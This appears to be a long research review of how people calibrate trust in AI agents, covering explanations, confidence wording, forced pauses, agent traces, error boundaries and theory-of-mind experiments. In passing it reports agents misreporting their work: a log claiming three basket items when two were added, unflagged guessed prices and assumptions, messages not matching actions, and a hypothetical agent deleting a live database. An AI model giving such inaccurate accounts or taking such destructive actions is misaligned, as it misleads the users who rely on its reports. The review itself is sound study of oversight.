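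All of these studies measure whether people regain trust in the agent, not whether they should. An apology does not make an agent more reliable. A language model can apologize convincingly after every error and may still repeat the error in the next session if nothing in the system has changed.

Explaining why an agent might err can also lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance even when these were unwarranted.

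An agent's explanation of a failure is more useful if it lets the user predict the next one. Suppose an agent deletes records from a company's live database and explains that it confused this database with the test copy. If that is true, the developer can give the two databases different passwords and check which one the agent is connected to before the next deletion. The developer can then trust the agent as much as before on other tasks, but less on deletions until the fix has been shown to work.

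## Which interface aids help people rely on an agent correctly?

A developer who can see which database an agent is connected to doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports. Designers have tried to give users this kind of help mainly through four aids: explanations of an agent's answer, statements of its confidence, pauses before the user can accept the answer, and records of what the agent did. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* expresses the usual hope that people who see an AI's uncertainty and the reasons for it will know when to look more closely. The experiments only partly support this hope.

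### Explanations that persuade

An AI's explanations can, in theory, help people spot bad reasons and reject the answer. People's accuracy did rise in several early experiments when the AI explained itself, but possibly for a different reason. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to copy it would have improved their results. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

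Their own experiment used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law school admission questions. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law school part.

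On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When the interface also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right. When it was wrong, people who saw explanations did worse on the beer reviews and the law questions.

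If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint. For the law questions, the researchers had to write plausible arguments for both right and wrong answers, and finding the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer takes much the same reasoning as answering the question.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer didn't tell them which answer was right.

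### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

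Highlighting the path did not clearly reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones, where tracing a path is far easier than finding one. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow. People who had them accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a person gains 100 points for a right answer and loses one point for each second of effort. A small maze takes 5 seconds to solve and a large one takes 60. Checking a highlighted path takes 5 seconds and checking written directions takes 30. One time in five, the check reveals an error and the person still has to solve the maze.

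| Situation | Accept the AI's answer | Solve the maze alone | Check first, solve if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no explanation | 80 | 95 | – |
| Large maze, no explanation | 80 | 40 | – |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 80 | 40 | 83 |
| Large maze, written directions | 80 | 40 | 58 |

Someone who picks the highest value in each row will solve the small maze, accept the AI's answer in the large one, and check the answer only if the path is highlighted. If a right answer is worth 500 points instead of 100, solving even the large maze without the AI (440) beats accepting its answer (400). Vasconcelos and colleagues found that raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents reduced people's overreliance.

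The example also suggests that an aid that gets people to check an agent's answers may stop working as the agent improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time, accepting its answer would be worth 99 points, and checking the highlighted path would be worth about 94. At these stakes, the check would be worth making only if it took less than half a second.

In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and the system that coloured the path already knew where the error was. Every wrong answer in these mazes also came with an explanation that exposed the mistake, but a language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible mistake.

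The two sets of experiments suggest that an aid works when it makes checking the answer independently easier than doing the task itself, and fails when it only makes the answer look well supported. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A citation would help if readers opened it, but those who only notice that it is there become more confident without seeing any more evidence.

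### Stated confidence

A confidence score is meant to show users where to focus. It can do this only if the agent is right more often when its confidence is high.

How an AI words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The rate for "I would answer it's" was 68%, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's", so people may treat an answer with no stated doubt as fairly confident. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, so smaller differences between phrases may be due to chance.

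*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people answer medical questions more accurately when a fictional AI search engine expresses doubt. When it did so in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and were more accurate, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

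Expressions of doubt help only if they accompany the answers most likely to be wrong. Agents as overconfident as those Kaddour and colleagues tested have serious difficulty meeting this condition.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the quality of an AI's self-assessment matters. Participants worked with two image classifiers, both 80% accurate, that signalled for help when their confidence was low. One based its confidence on the probability it gave its chosen label, which is often high even for wrong labels. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was right. Participants saw each picture and had five seconds to decide whether to label it themselves. They learned the classifier's label only after deciding.

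In the first round, people working with the classifier that assessed itself better let through 2.4 errors in 50 pictures on average, compared with 4.8 with the other classifier. They took over unnecessarily about four times instead of nine. The final labels were 95% accurate instead of 90%, and people reported 34% more trust. A second round, with a different method for deciding when to ask, gave similar results.

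A classifier that asks for help at the right times is more useful to its partner, so it deserves some extra trust even if it is no more accurate. The sample is a larger concern than this extra trust, because it consisted of 16 engineers and scientists from the laboratory that ran the study. They also worked with clear pictures of things such as cats and ships, which they could easily label themselves. A request for help is much less useful when the person can't do the task either.

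An interface could also intervene only when a person seems to trust the agent too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people look for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection could become less reliable with the weather. The system monitored how people relied on the drone and showed them a cue to reconsider when their trust seemed misplaced. According to Warmsley and colleagues, the cues improved trust and team performance.

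Occasional warnings are probably harder to ignore than a score that is always on the screen, but they only work if the system can detect when its reliability has dropped. A drone can use the weather as a clue, but a coding agent may have no comparable sign that it has misunderstood a request.

### Making people pause

A designer can also make people think before they accept an agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements.

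Researchers analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered explained suggestions, but misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The researchers tried three ways to make people think: making them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, requiring a click to see it, and asking for a decision before showing it. Other participants saw the explained suggestion immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

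| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced overreliance on this first choice. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who were forced to think were still much less likely to be right about the misidentified meals than people with no AI.

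The last row of the table is less encouraging because accuracy over all the meals barely changed. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when a suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% with forced thinking. With forced thinking, people seem to have rejected more bad advice but also some good advice. That could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

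Buçinca and colleagues describe a conflict between how well an aid works and how much people like it. People found the forced-thinking designs significantly more complex. Average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were also lower with these designs, but not significantly. Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an aid meant to make people sceptical.

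The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, as measured by the Need for Cognition questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people with high scores and from 3% to 6% among people with low scores, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the difference in benefit may appear mainly in harder decisions.

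Pauses add more time to an agent session than to a short experiment. A 30-second wait before each of 200 actions would add 100 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction only at strategic points. If only the 20 riskiest actions required a wait, the waits would total ten minutes, but something would first have to identify those actions.

### Reading what an agent did

An agent that works through many steps usually leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. A user who was away can in principle use it to find where the agent went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, the research prototype that gives users five places to step in. Each study had 12 participants, employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents.

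In the first, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna appetisers from a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 was wrong for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added to the basket, but the basket contained only two.

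In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Many found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd.

The second study compared three shorter summaries. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether answers to finished tasks were correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes. The citation design gave a written account with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum membership would not include guests.

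| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A sensible series of steps can still contain a misread price, and the flowchart showed the steps most prominently. But each design came with its own three tasks, two of them with wrong answers, so the errors in the flowchart's tasks may have been harder to catch. People took longest with the specification, partly because they kept returning to the full trace to understand the context.

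For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

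| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the person missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

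Hedges' g, which Vaccaro and colleagues also used, measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. When people caught an error, the new interface saved them 41 seconds on average. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the saving was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or a g of 0.65 after correcting for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

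With each interface, people judged 24 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the wrong ones. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it left them more confident about the 11 they missed.

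### What twelve people can show

These results establish little. The confidence interval for accuracy ranges from the interface making people noticeably worse to making them much better. The time saved on caught errors could also be zero. The interval for people's confidence when they missed errors only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it compares just 11 judgements with 11 others, some of them from the same people.

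A study in which 12 people try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. "No meaningful gain" therefore means only that this study did not find one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and report effect sizes and intervals instead of claiming significance.

Small studies are better at showing what kinds of mistakes people make than how often they make them. If a quarter of users make a particular mistake, a study of 12 participants has about a 97% chance of including at least one who makes it. So the finding that participants accept a wrong answer because the process looks reasonable is more dependable than any of the percentages, at least for technology workers who have used agents before.

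### Approving the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the appeal of a reasonable process on a larger scale. In a simulated environment, 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agents made a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage.

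The agents could work well when the plan was good and users stepped in when needed during execution. But users easily misplaced their trust when a plan only seemed plausible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the study as showing that involving users in planning does not help them trust agents appropriately.

This fits the rule about checks that take little effort. Users can't tell from rereading a plan that a museum is closed on Saturdays, but they can see its opening days on the booking page once the agent is at work. Joint planning is still a good time for users to state their preferences, because they know these themselves and have nothing to verify.

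### Results that fit the rule poorly

The highlighted paths did not clearly reduce overreliance in the medium mazes, although they should have made those mazes easier to check too. The estimate was in the expected direction but uncertain, so there may have been a small effect. Checking may also have to be much easier than doing the task before people change their habits.

The book review results in Bansal's experiment are harder to explain. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made people about five percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the same kind of highlighting did harm on the beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to people working alone. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have seen the AI make clear mistakes and started to ignore it. If so,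 they avoided its errors because they knew its record, not because of the explanations.

Forced pauses reduced overreliance without making anything easier to check. They can still fit the same reasoning about effort, because someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses no extra time by thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret these designs as changing how much effort each option takes. The rule should therefore compare the effort of checking with that of accepting, as well as with that of doing the task.

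The image classifiers are an exception. Participants could not check the classifier's label because they decided whether to step in before seeing it. They did better because the requests for help came at the right times. A reliable warning can replace a check, but only if somebody has tested the warning against known answers, as Warmsley and colleagues did.

The checklist in the third Magentic-UI study seems to be the opposite case, since it made checking faster but people still missed as many errors. Many participants used the browser to redo tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. The ticks also weren't an independent check, because they came from the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers gave that requirement a green tick. For someone buying museum tickets, a tick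 beside "Saturday" would be more useful if it came from the date on the booking confirmation.

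## Does collaboration improve when people and agents understand each other?

A log or checklist shows a user what an agent has done. People who work together also rely on knowing what the other person means, already knows and will probably do next. Psychologists have studied this understanding between people for decades, and more recent experiments test whether it also helps people who work with agents.

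### What teammates need to know

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation build common ground, the knowledge they share and know that they share. What someone says becomes part of the common ground only when the speaker has evidence that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod may be enough after a remark about the weather, but someone who gives a phone number usually waits to hear it repeated. People in a text chat can't see each other nod or frown, so they have to put this evidence into words.

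Suppose a user asks an agent for museum tickets "for Saturday". If the agent replies "Two tickets for Saturday 14 March?", the user can confirm or correct the date. If it replies "Sure, I'll get those now", the user can't tell whether they mean the same Saturday.

In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues listed what automation needs to be a good team player. Team members must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect each other, and keep their common ground up to date. For example, two people carrying a sofa downstairs each need to know when the other is about to turn and be able to call a halt.

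Agents can fail on either of the middle two. Players in the missile game described earlier did better with an agent that always missed in the same direction, because they could predict its errors. The developer who found that an agent ignored corrections in the middle of a task had the other problem. Predicting the agent's next step was little use without a way to change it.

### Three kinds of understanding

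Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others want, know and believe, and to predict their behaviour from that. In work with agents, the phrase can mean three things.

Mutual understanding between a person and an agent has three parts. The first is the person's mental model of the agent, their working idea of what it can do and how it will behave. For example, a developer may have learned that an agent skips the tests unless told to run them. The second is the agent's model of the person, such as a stored note that this developer dislikes large changes. The third is each one's idea of how the other sees them. A developer who asked a basic question yesterday may suspect that the agent now treats them as a beginner, and so mention their experience before asking the next question.

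Improving one of these may not improve the others. For example, an agent could predict its user's requests very well while the user cannot predict when the agent will fail.

### Learning where an agent fails

When people decide whether to accept an agent's work, the most useful part of their mental model is knowing when the agent is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between an AI's successes and failures its error boundary. They studied what makes this boundary easy to learn, using an abstract game in which people decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations.

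People formed better mental models when the boundary between the AI's successes and failures was simple and the AI failed consistently on one side of it. "It fails on database changes" is a simple boundary. "It fails on changes to large tables, but only on older servers and only when another program is using the tables" is much harder to discover. A boundary is also hard to learn if the agent fails on some database changes and succeeds on others that look the same. An agent with slightly lower accuracy could therefore be the better partner if its user can tell when to take over.

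People can learn where an agent fails only if they find out which of its answers were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together when participants were told the outcomes of their decisions. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause.

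An update can make this knowledge out of date. Bansal and others showed in related work that a more accurate version of an AI can make the team perform worse if it introduces errors where the old version was reliable. In an invented example, a developer has learned that an agent handles code edits perfectly and always fails on database changes, so the developer makes every database change by hand and gets them all right.

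| Jobs done correctly | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Code edits by the agent (of 80) | 80 | 72 |
| Database changes by the agent (of 20) | 0 | 18 |
| All jobs, agent alone (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| All jobs, with the developer making the database changes | 100 | 92 |

The team now gets eight fewer jobs right, even though the agent gets ten more right. The developer will eventually notice that edits are going wrong, but if the new errors follow no pattern, catching them means checking all 80 edits.

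Bansal's group proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Developers can train the new version with an extra penalty for getting those cases wrong, which usually lowers accuracy a little. This is straightforward for a system that sorts pictures, but nobody can list everything a coding agent used to do correctly. A company could still keep a set of jobs that its staff no longer check and test the new version on them before switching.

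### Are some people better at working with AI?

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with and without an AI's help. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people without help got about 56% of the questions right. On their own, GPT-4o got 71% right and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 39%.

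Riedl and Weidmann estimate that help from GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and help from Llama by 23. Adding these gains to the 56% average gives about 85% and 79%, which would beat both the person and the AI alone. The sums are rough because the estimates adjust for question difficulty and user ability. Still, the result is much better than the average in Vaccaro's meta-analyses, where the combination did worse than the better partner alone.

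The statistical model gave each person separate scores for solving problems alone and solving them with AI, and these turned out to be distinct abilities. People with better theory of mind did better with AI, but no better alone. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others explained how much mathematics they knew and asked for an explanation at that level. How well the same person took the AI's perspective also changed from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it.

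*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the simpler explanation that the gains came from copying the AI's answers. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it could not solve (a correlation of 0.80), and copying would help only with the first kind. The paper also reports that people with no measured theory of mind got no benefit from the AI, but the estimate was −0.07 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so a substantial benefit or harm is also possible.

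The study did not train anyone in theory of mind, so it can't show that such training would help. Someone who forgets to include the question may be careless rather than unable to imagine what information the AI has. Careful writing would also improve people's results with an AI without improving their results when they work alone. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants better answers, since the practical advice either way is to give the AI the information it lacks.

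An earlier study, *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2023), found a similar link among 145 people in 29 all-human teams. Westby and Riedl estimated theory of mind from the teams' chat messages. The first quarter of the messages explained about 8% of the variation in the teams' final performance, more than earlier methods did.

### Inferring a person's goal

An agent can also try to work out what its human partner wants, and often has to do so from behaviour alone. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible goal according to how well that goal predicts what the person just did.

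Suppose a person and a robot share a kitchen, and the person is equally likely to be making soup or salad. The person takes a step towards the onions. Someone making soup would take that step with probability 0.8, and someone making salad with probability 0.3. The probability of soup is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

If the person takes a second step in the same direction, and the two steps are independent once the goal is fixed, the calculation becomes

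(0.5 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.320 ÷ 0.365 ≈ 0.88

The robot might now fill a pot with water. If a mistake would be serious, the robot should wait for more evidence or ask, as in the earlier calculations about deferral.

The method can give wrong answers when its assumptions don't hold. Steps are rarely independent, because people tend to keep walking the way they are already going, so a robot that treats each step as new evidence becomes too confident. The person may also have stepped towards the onions only to get out of the robot's way. In that case the step is equally likely under both goals, and the probability of soup should stay at 0.5. If the person is making an omelette, a robot that considers only soup and salad will become more and more certain of a wrong answer.

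### Training agents to play with people

The best-known tests of whether agents benefit from modelling people use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a cramped kitchen and cook and serve dishes under a time limit. In these tests, one cook is a person and the other is an agent.

An agent can learn a game by playing with copies of itself, a method called self-play. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that such agents coordinated very well with their copies and much worse with people. The agents had learned to rely on a partner that moved as they would. When a person took another route, the person and the agent blocked each other. Carroll's team built a model of human play from recorded games and trained agents with that model as their partner. These agents did better with real people than the self-play agents did.

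DJ Strouse and colleagues found in 2021 that agents could learn to work with people without any recordings of human play. They trained an agent with many different partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. It scored higher with people than agents trained on a model of human behaviour did, and people preferred playing with it. Training with varied partners may have helped because the agent learned to cope with different players instead of expecting an average one.

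Newer agents try to infer their partner's intentions during the game. *DPMT* (2025) describes an agent built on a language model that scored higher in a cooking game when it had a module for this. But the human players in that experiment followed a fixed strategy, which made their intentions much easier to infer than those of someone who changes their mind during the game.

### Movements that reveal a goal

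People also need to understand what an agent is trying to do. In 2013 Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable robot motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect when they already know the robot's goal, and legible if it lets them work out the goal quickly when they don't. When a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, the predictable motion is a straight line, but for most of the way that line points almost equally at both cups. If the hand swings out to one side first, the path is longer and less expected, but anyone watching can soon tell which cup the robot is reaching for.

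Suppose the robot in the kitchen example is now the one that may be making soup or salad. The direct step towards the onions has probability 0.8 if it is making soup and 0.3 if it is making salad, so seeing that step raises the probability of soup to 0.73. Suppose a wide step, well clear of the lettuce, has probability 0.2 for soup and 0.02 for salad. This legible step is much less predictable, but it is ten times as likely if the robot is making soup, so it raises the probability of soup to about 0.91, which is more than two direct steps would.

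*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports an experiment with 300 people recruited online. Each person and an agent moved through separate environments and scored only if both reached the same kind of goal, such as a red star, within a time limit, so the person had to guess which goal the agent was heading for. Agents trained with a model of human behaviour did better than self-play agents (p = 0.017). Agents that also took account of what people would believe about their intentions did better still (p < 0.0001).

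This is some of the clearest evidence that modelling a partner's beliefs can improve a team's results, because it comes from real people and an objective score. But the task suits the method unusually well, since the only hard part was guessing the other player's goal. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug already knows its goal, and is more likely to need a warning that it plans to do so by rewriting the login system.

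### A shared burger kitchen

In a mutual theory of mind, a person and an agent each form a model of the other and revise it as they interact. Qiaosi Wang and Ashok Goel proposed a framework for this in 2022 with three elements: interpretation, feedback and mutuality. For example, a user asks an agent to "make the report shorter", and the agent interprets this as a request to cut the appendix. The shortened report gives the user feedback on how the agent understood the request. If the user replies "keep the tables", the agent gets feedback too. Mutuality means that both sides keep shaping each other's interpretations.

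*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the agent's half of this process helps. Each participant cooked with an agent based on GPT-4o mini in a version of Overcooked. The kitchen was a narrow ring around a counter, so the two cooks could easily get in each other's way. They made three kinds of burger, and the beef caught fire if they left it in the pan too long. Each burger earned 15 to 25 points, and each missed order or wrong dish lost them 10.

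Each participant played three games with each of two agents, which were identical except that one had a theory-of-mind module. This module regularly used the game so far to generate a short description of the player's habits, for example preparing bread first and taking the most urgent orders. The description could include advice to the agent to adapt. Participants knew there were two agents, which had different colours, but not how else they differed.

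The researchers also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages. People sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need beef", and the agent wrote up to ten words. Of the 80 participants, 68 gave usable data. The table shows the average of each person's best score with each agent.

| Who could send messages | People | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
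|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The theory-of-mind module did not significantly change the score. Across all 68 people, the best scores averaged 171.5 without it and 171.3 with it. The module increased the agent's share of the work by only about two percentage points.

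The module had a clearer effect on how people felt. After each game, participants rated their agreement with statements about their partner. When the module was on, their agreement was higher by about a third of a standard deviation for "I feel the agent understands me" and by less than a fifth for "I understand the agent". Both differences were statistically significant. People judged whether the agent understood them mostly by how well it coordinated with them, for instance whether it avoided repeating their work.

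A person can therefore feel better understood by an agent without the team doing any better. A company that tested these agents only with a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the module worked. However, a more pleasant partner has some value in itself, and people might use it for longer.

The module may also have been too weak to raise scores. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired both agents with a simple computer-controlled cook for ten games each. The agent with the module averaged 136 points and the one without it averaged 115.5. The researchers call this conclusive, but scores varied so much between games that the gap could plausibly be due to chance. A newer model might infer people's plans faster and more accurately, so the main experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a better agent.

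### When talking gets in the way

Teams scored lowest when both cooks could send messages, which were meant to help them coordinate, and highest when neither could. The gap was about 15 points, roughly the value of one lettuce burger. Teams with two-way messages also had more failures, such as fires and missed orders, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

Participants said sending messages added to their workload, but this can't explain much of the gap, because most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. The agent's messages may have been more distracting. Most people who received them said they were hard to follow while cooking, and some noticed that the agent's words did not match its actions. Others said the messages saved them from doing work the agent had already started. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so chance differences between their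 members may also explain some of the gap.

Time pressure probably matters a great deal. A cook who stops to read may burn the beef, but a developer loses little by reading a question before the agent starts work. In slower tasks, too little communication can be the larger problem. Yijia Shao and colleagues built Collaborative Gym, where a person and an agent share a workspace for jobs such as planning a trip or analysing a table of data. Either can act or send a message at any time. Collaborating agents often did better work than fully autonomous ones, but many sessions went wrong because the agent didn't report what it was doing, ignored a message or didn't ask for information it needed.

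*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* used the same environment to study the effect of adding people to a team. In 1,482 sessions with simulated collaborators, adding one with relevant knowledge could lower the team's performance if the team had no structure for coordinating contributions. Another collaborator brings more knowledge, but also more messages to read and more chances that two members will duplicate or undo each other's work. Simulated people don't get tired or annoyed, so the performance of real teams might drop even more.

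### What theory-of-mind tests measure

Researchers often test a language model's theory of mind with short stories. In a typical one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model must predict where Sally will look for it. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests reveal little about how a model will work with people, because the model reads about a fixed situation, whereas a collaborator takes part in one that keeps changing.

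In one set of tests, GPT-4 answered about 90% of questions correctly when asked what a character knew, but only about 50% when asked to predict what the character would do, and 15% when asked whether the character had behaved reasonably. A model can evidently state that someone doesn't know something without using that fact in its next answer. Current models may score higher, but the gap shows why a high score on questions about what people know is poor evidence that a model can predict or judge their behavior.

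Yin and colleagues also claim that language models only match patterns and have no real theory of mind. Their practical argument doesn't depend on this, since a thermostat can keep a room comfortable without understanding comfort. Their use of Zhang's experiment as support is less convincing. They write that what mattered in it was "enhancing human understanding of the agent", but teams whose human members understood the agent slightly better did not score any higher. The experiment also did not show that giving an agent theory of mind hinders collaboration, because the drop in scores was associated with messages, not with the theory-of-mind module.

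In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) test the critique more directly. They took four methods that raise models' scores on theory-of-mind stories and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Two methods were instructions, such as telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and two involved further training. The models then held conversations with simulated users.

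On tasks with a definite goal, such as solving problems, writing code and editing documents, no method gave a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o and a simulated user answered 83.2% of the questions correctly without the methods, and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. On emotional support, GPT-4o's ratings improved significantly, for example from 7.37 to 7.58 on one counselling benchmark, but the two training methods lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

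The team also asked 100 people to discuss a problem such as a job crisis in a three-round conversation and rank anonymous replies from different versions of the same model. Random ranking would have given each of the four GPT-4o versions an average rank of 2.5. The actual averages ranged from 2.43 to 2.56, and the differences were not significant, so people could barely notice whatever the methods had improved.

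### Predicting the user's next reply

Training on stories may be the wrong kind of practice. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small assistant to predict how its user would reply. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, submit its last draft as final, or write a new draft. It predicts the user's response to each new draft before the user sees it. If it predicts a complaint, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to a limit.

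Suppose a user asks for a two-page proposal for the finance department. The assistant drafts three pages about the technology, predicts the reply "This is too long, and where are the costs?", and rewrites the draft before showing it. The user doesn't have to read a bad draft and explain what is wrong with it. This method can't supply facts that only the user knows, such as the budget, so the assistant also has to learn when to ask.

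During training, a larger language model played the user. It replied to the drafts the assistant showed and later to those the assistant had discarded, so the assistant could learn from both. Final accuracy on mathematics problems was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% with ordinary training. In a separate comparison, training on predictions reduced user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and the work also improved.

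Encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores in all three kinds of task. In HiL-Bench, agents did badly because they rarely asked about missing information. These results are compatible because a question helps when the answer would change what the assistant does, and rewarding the number of questions also rewards questions whose answers would change nothing.

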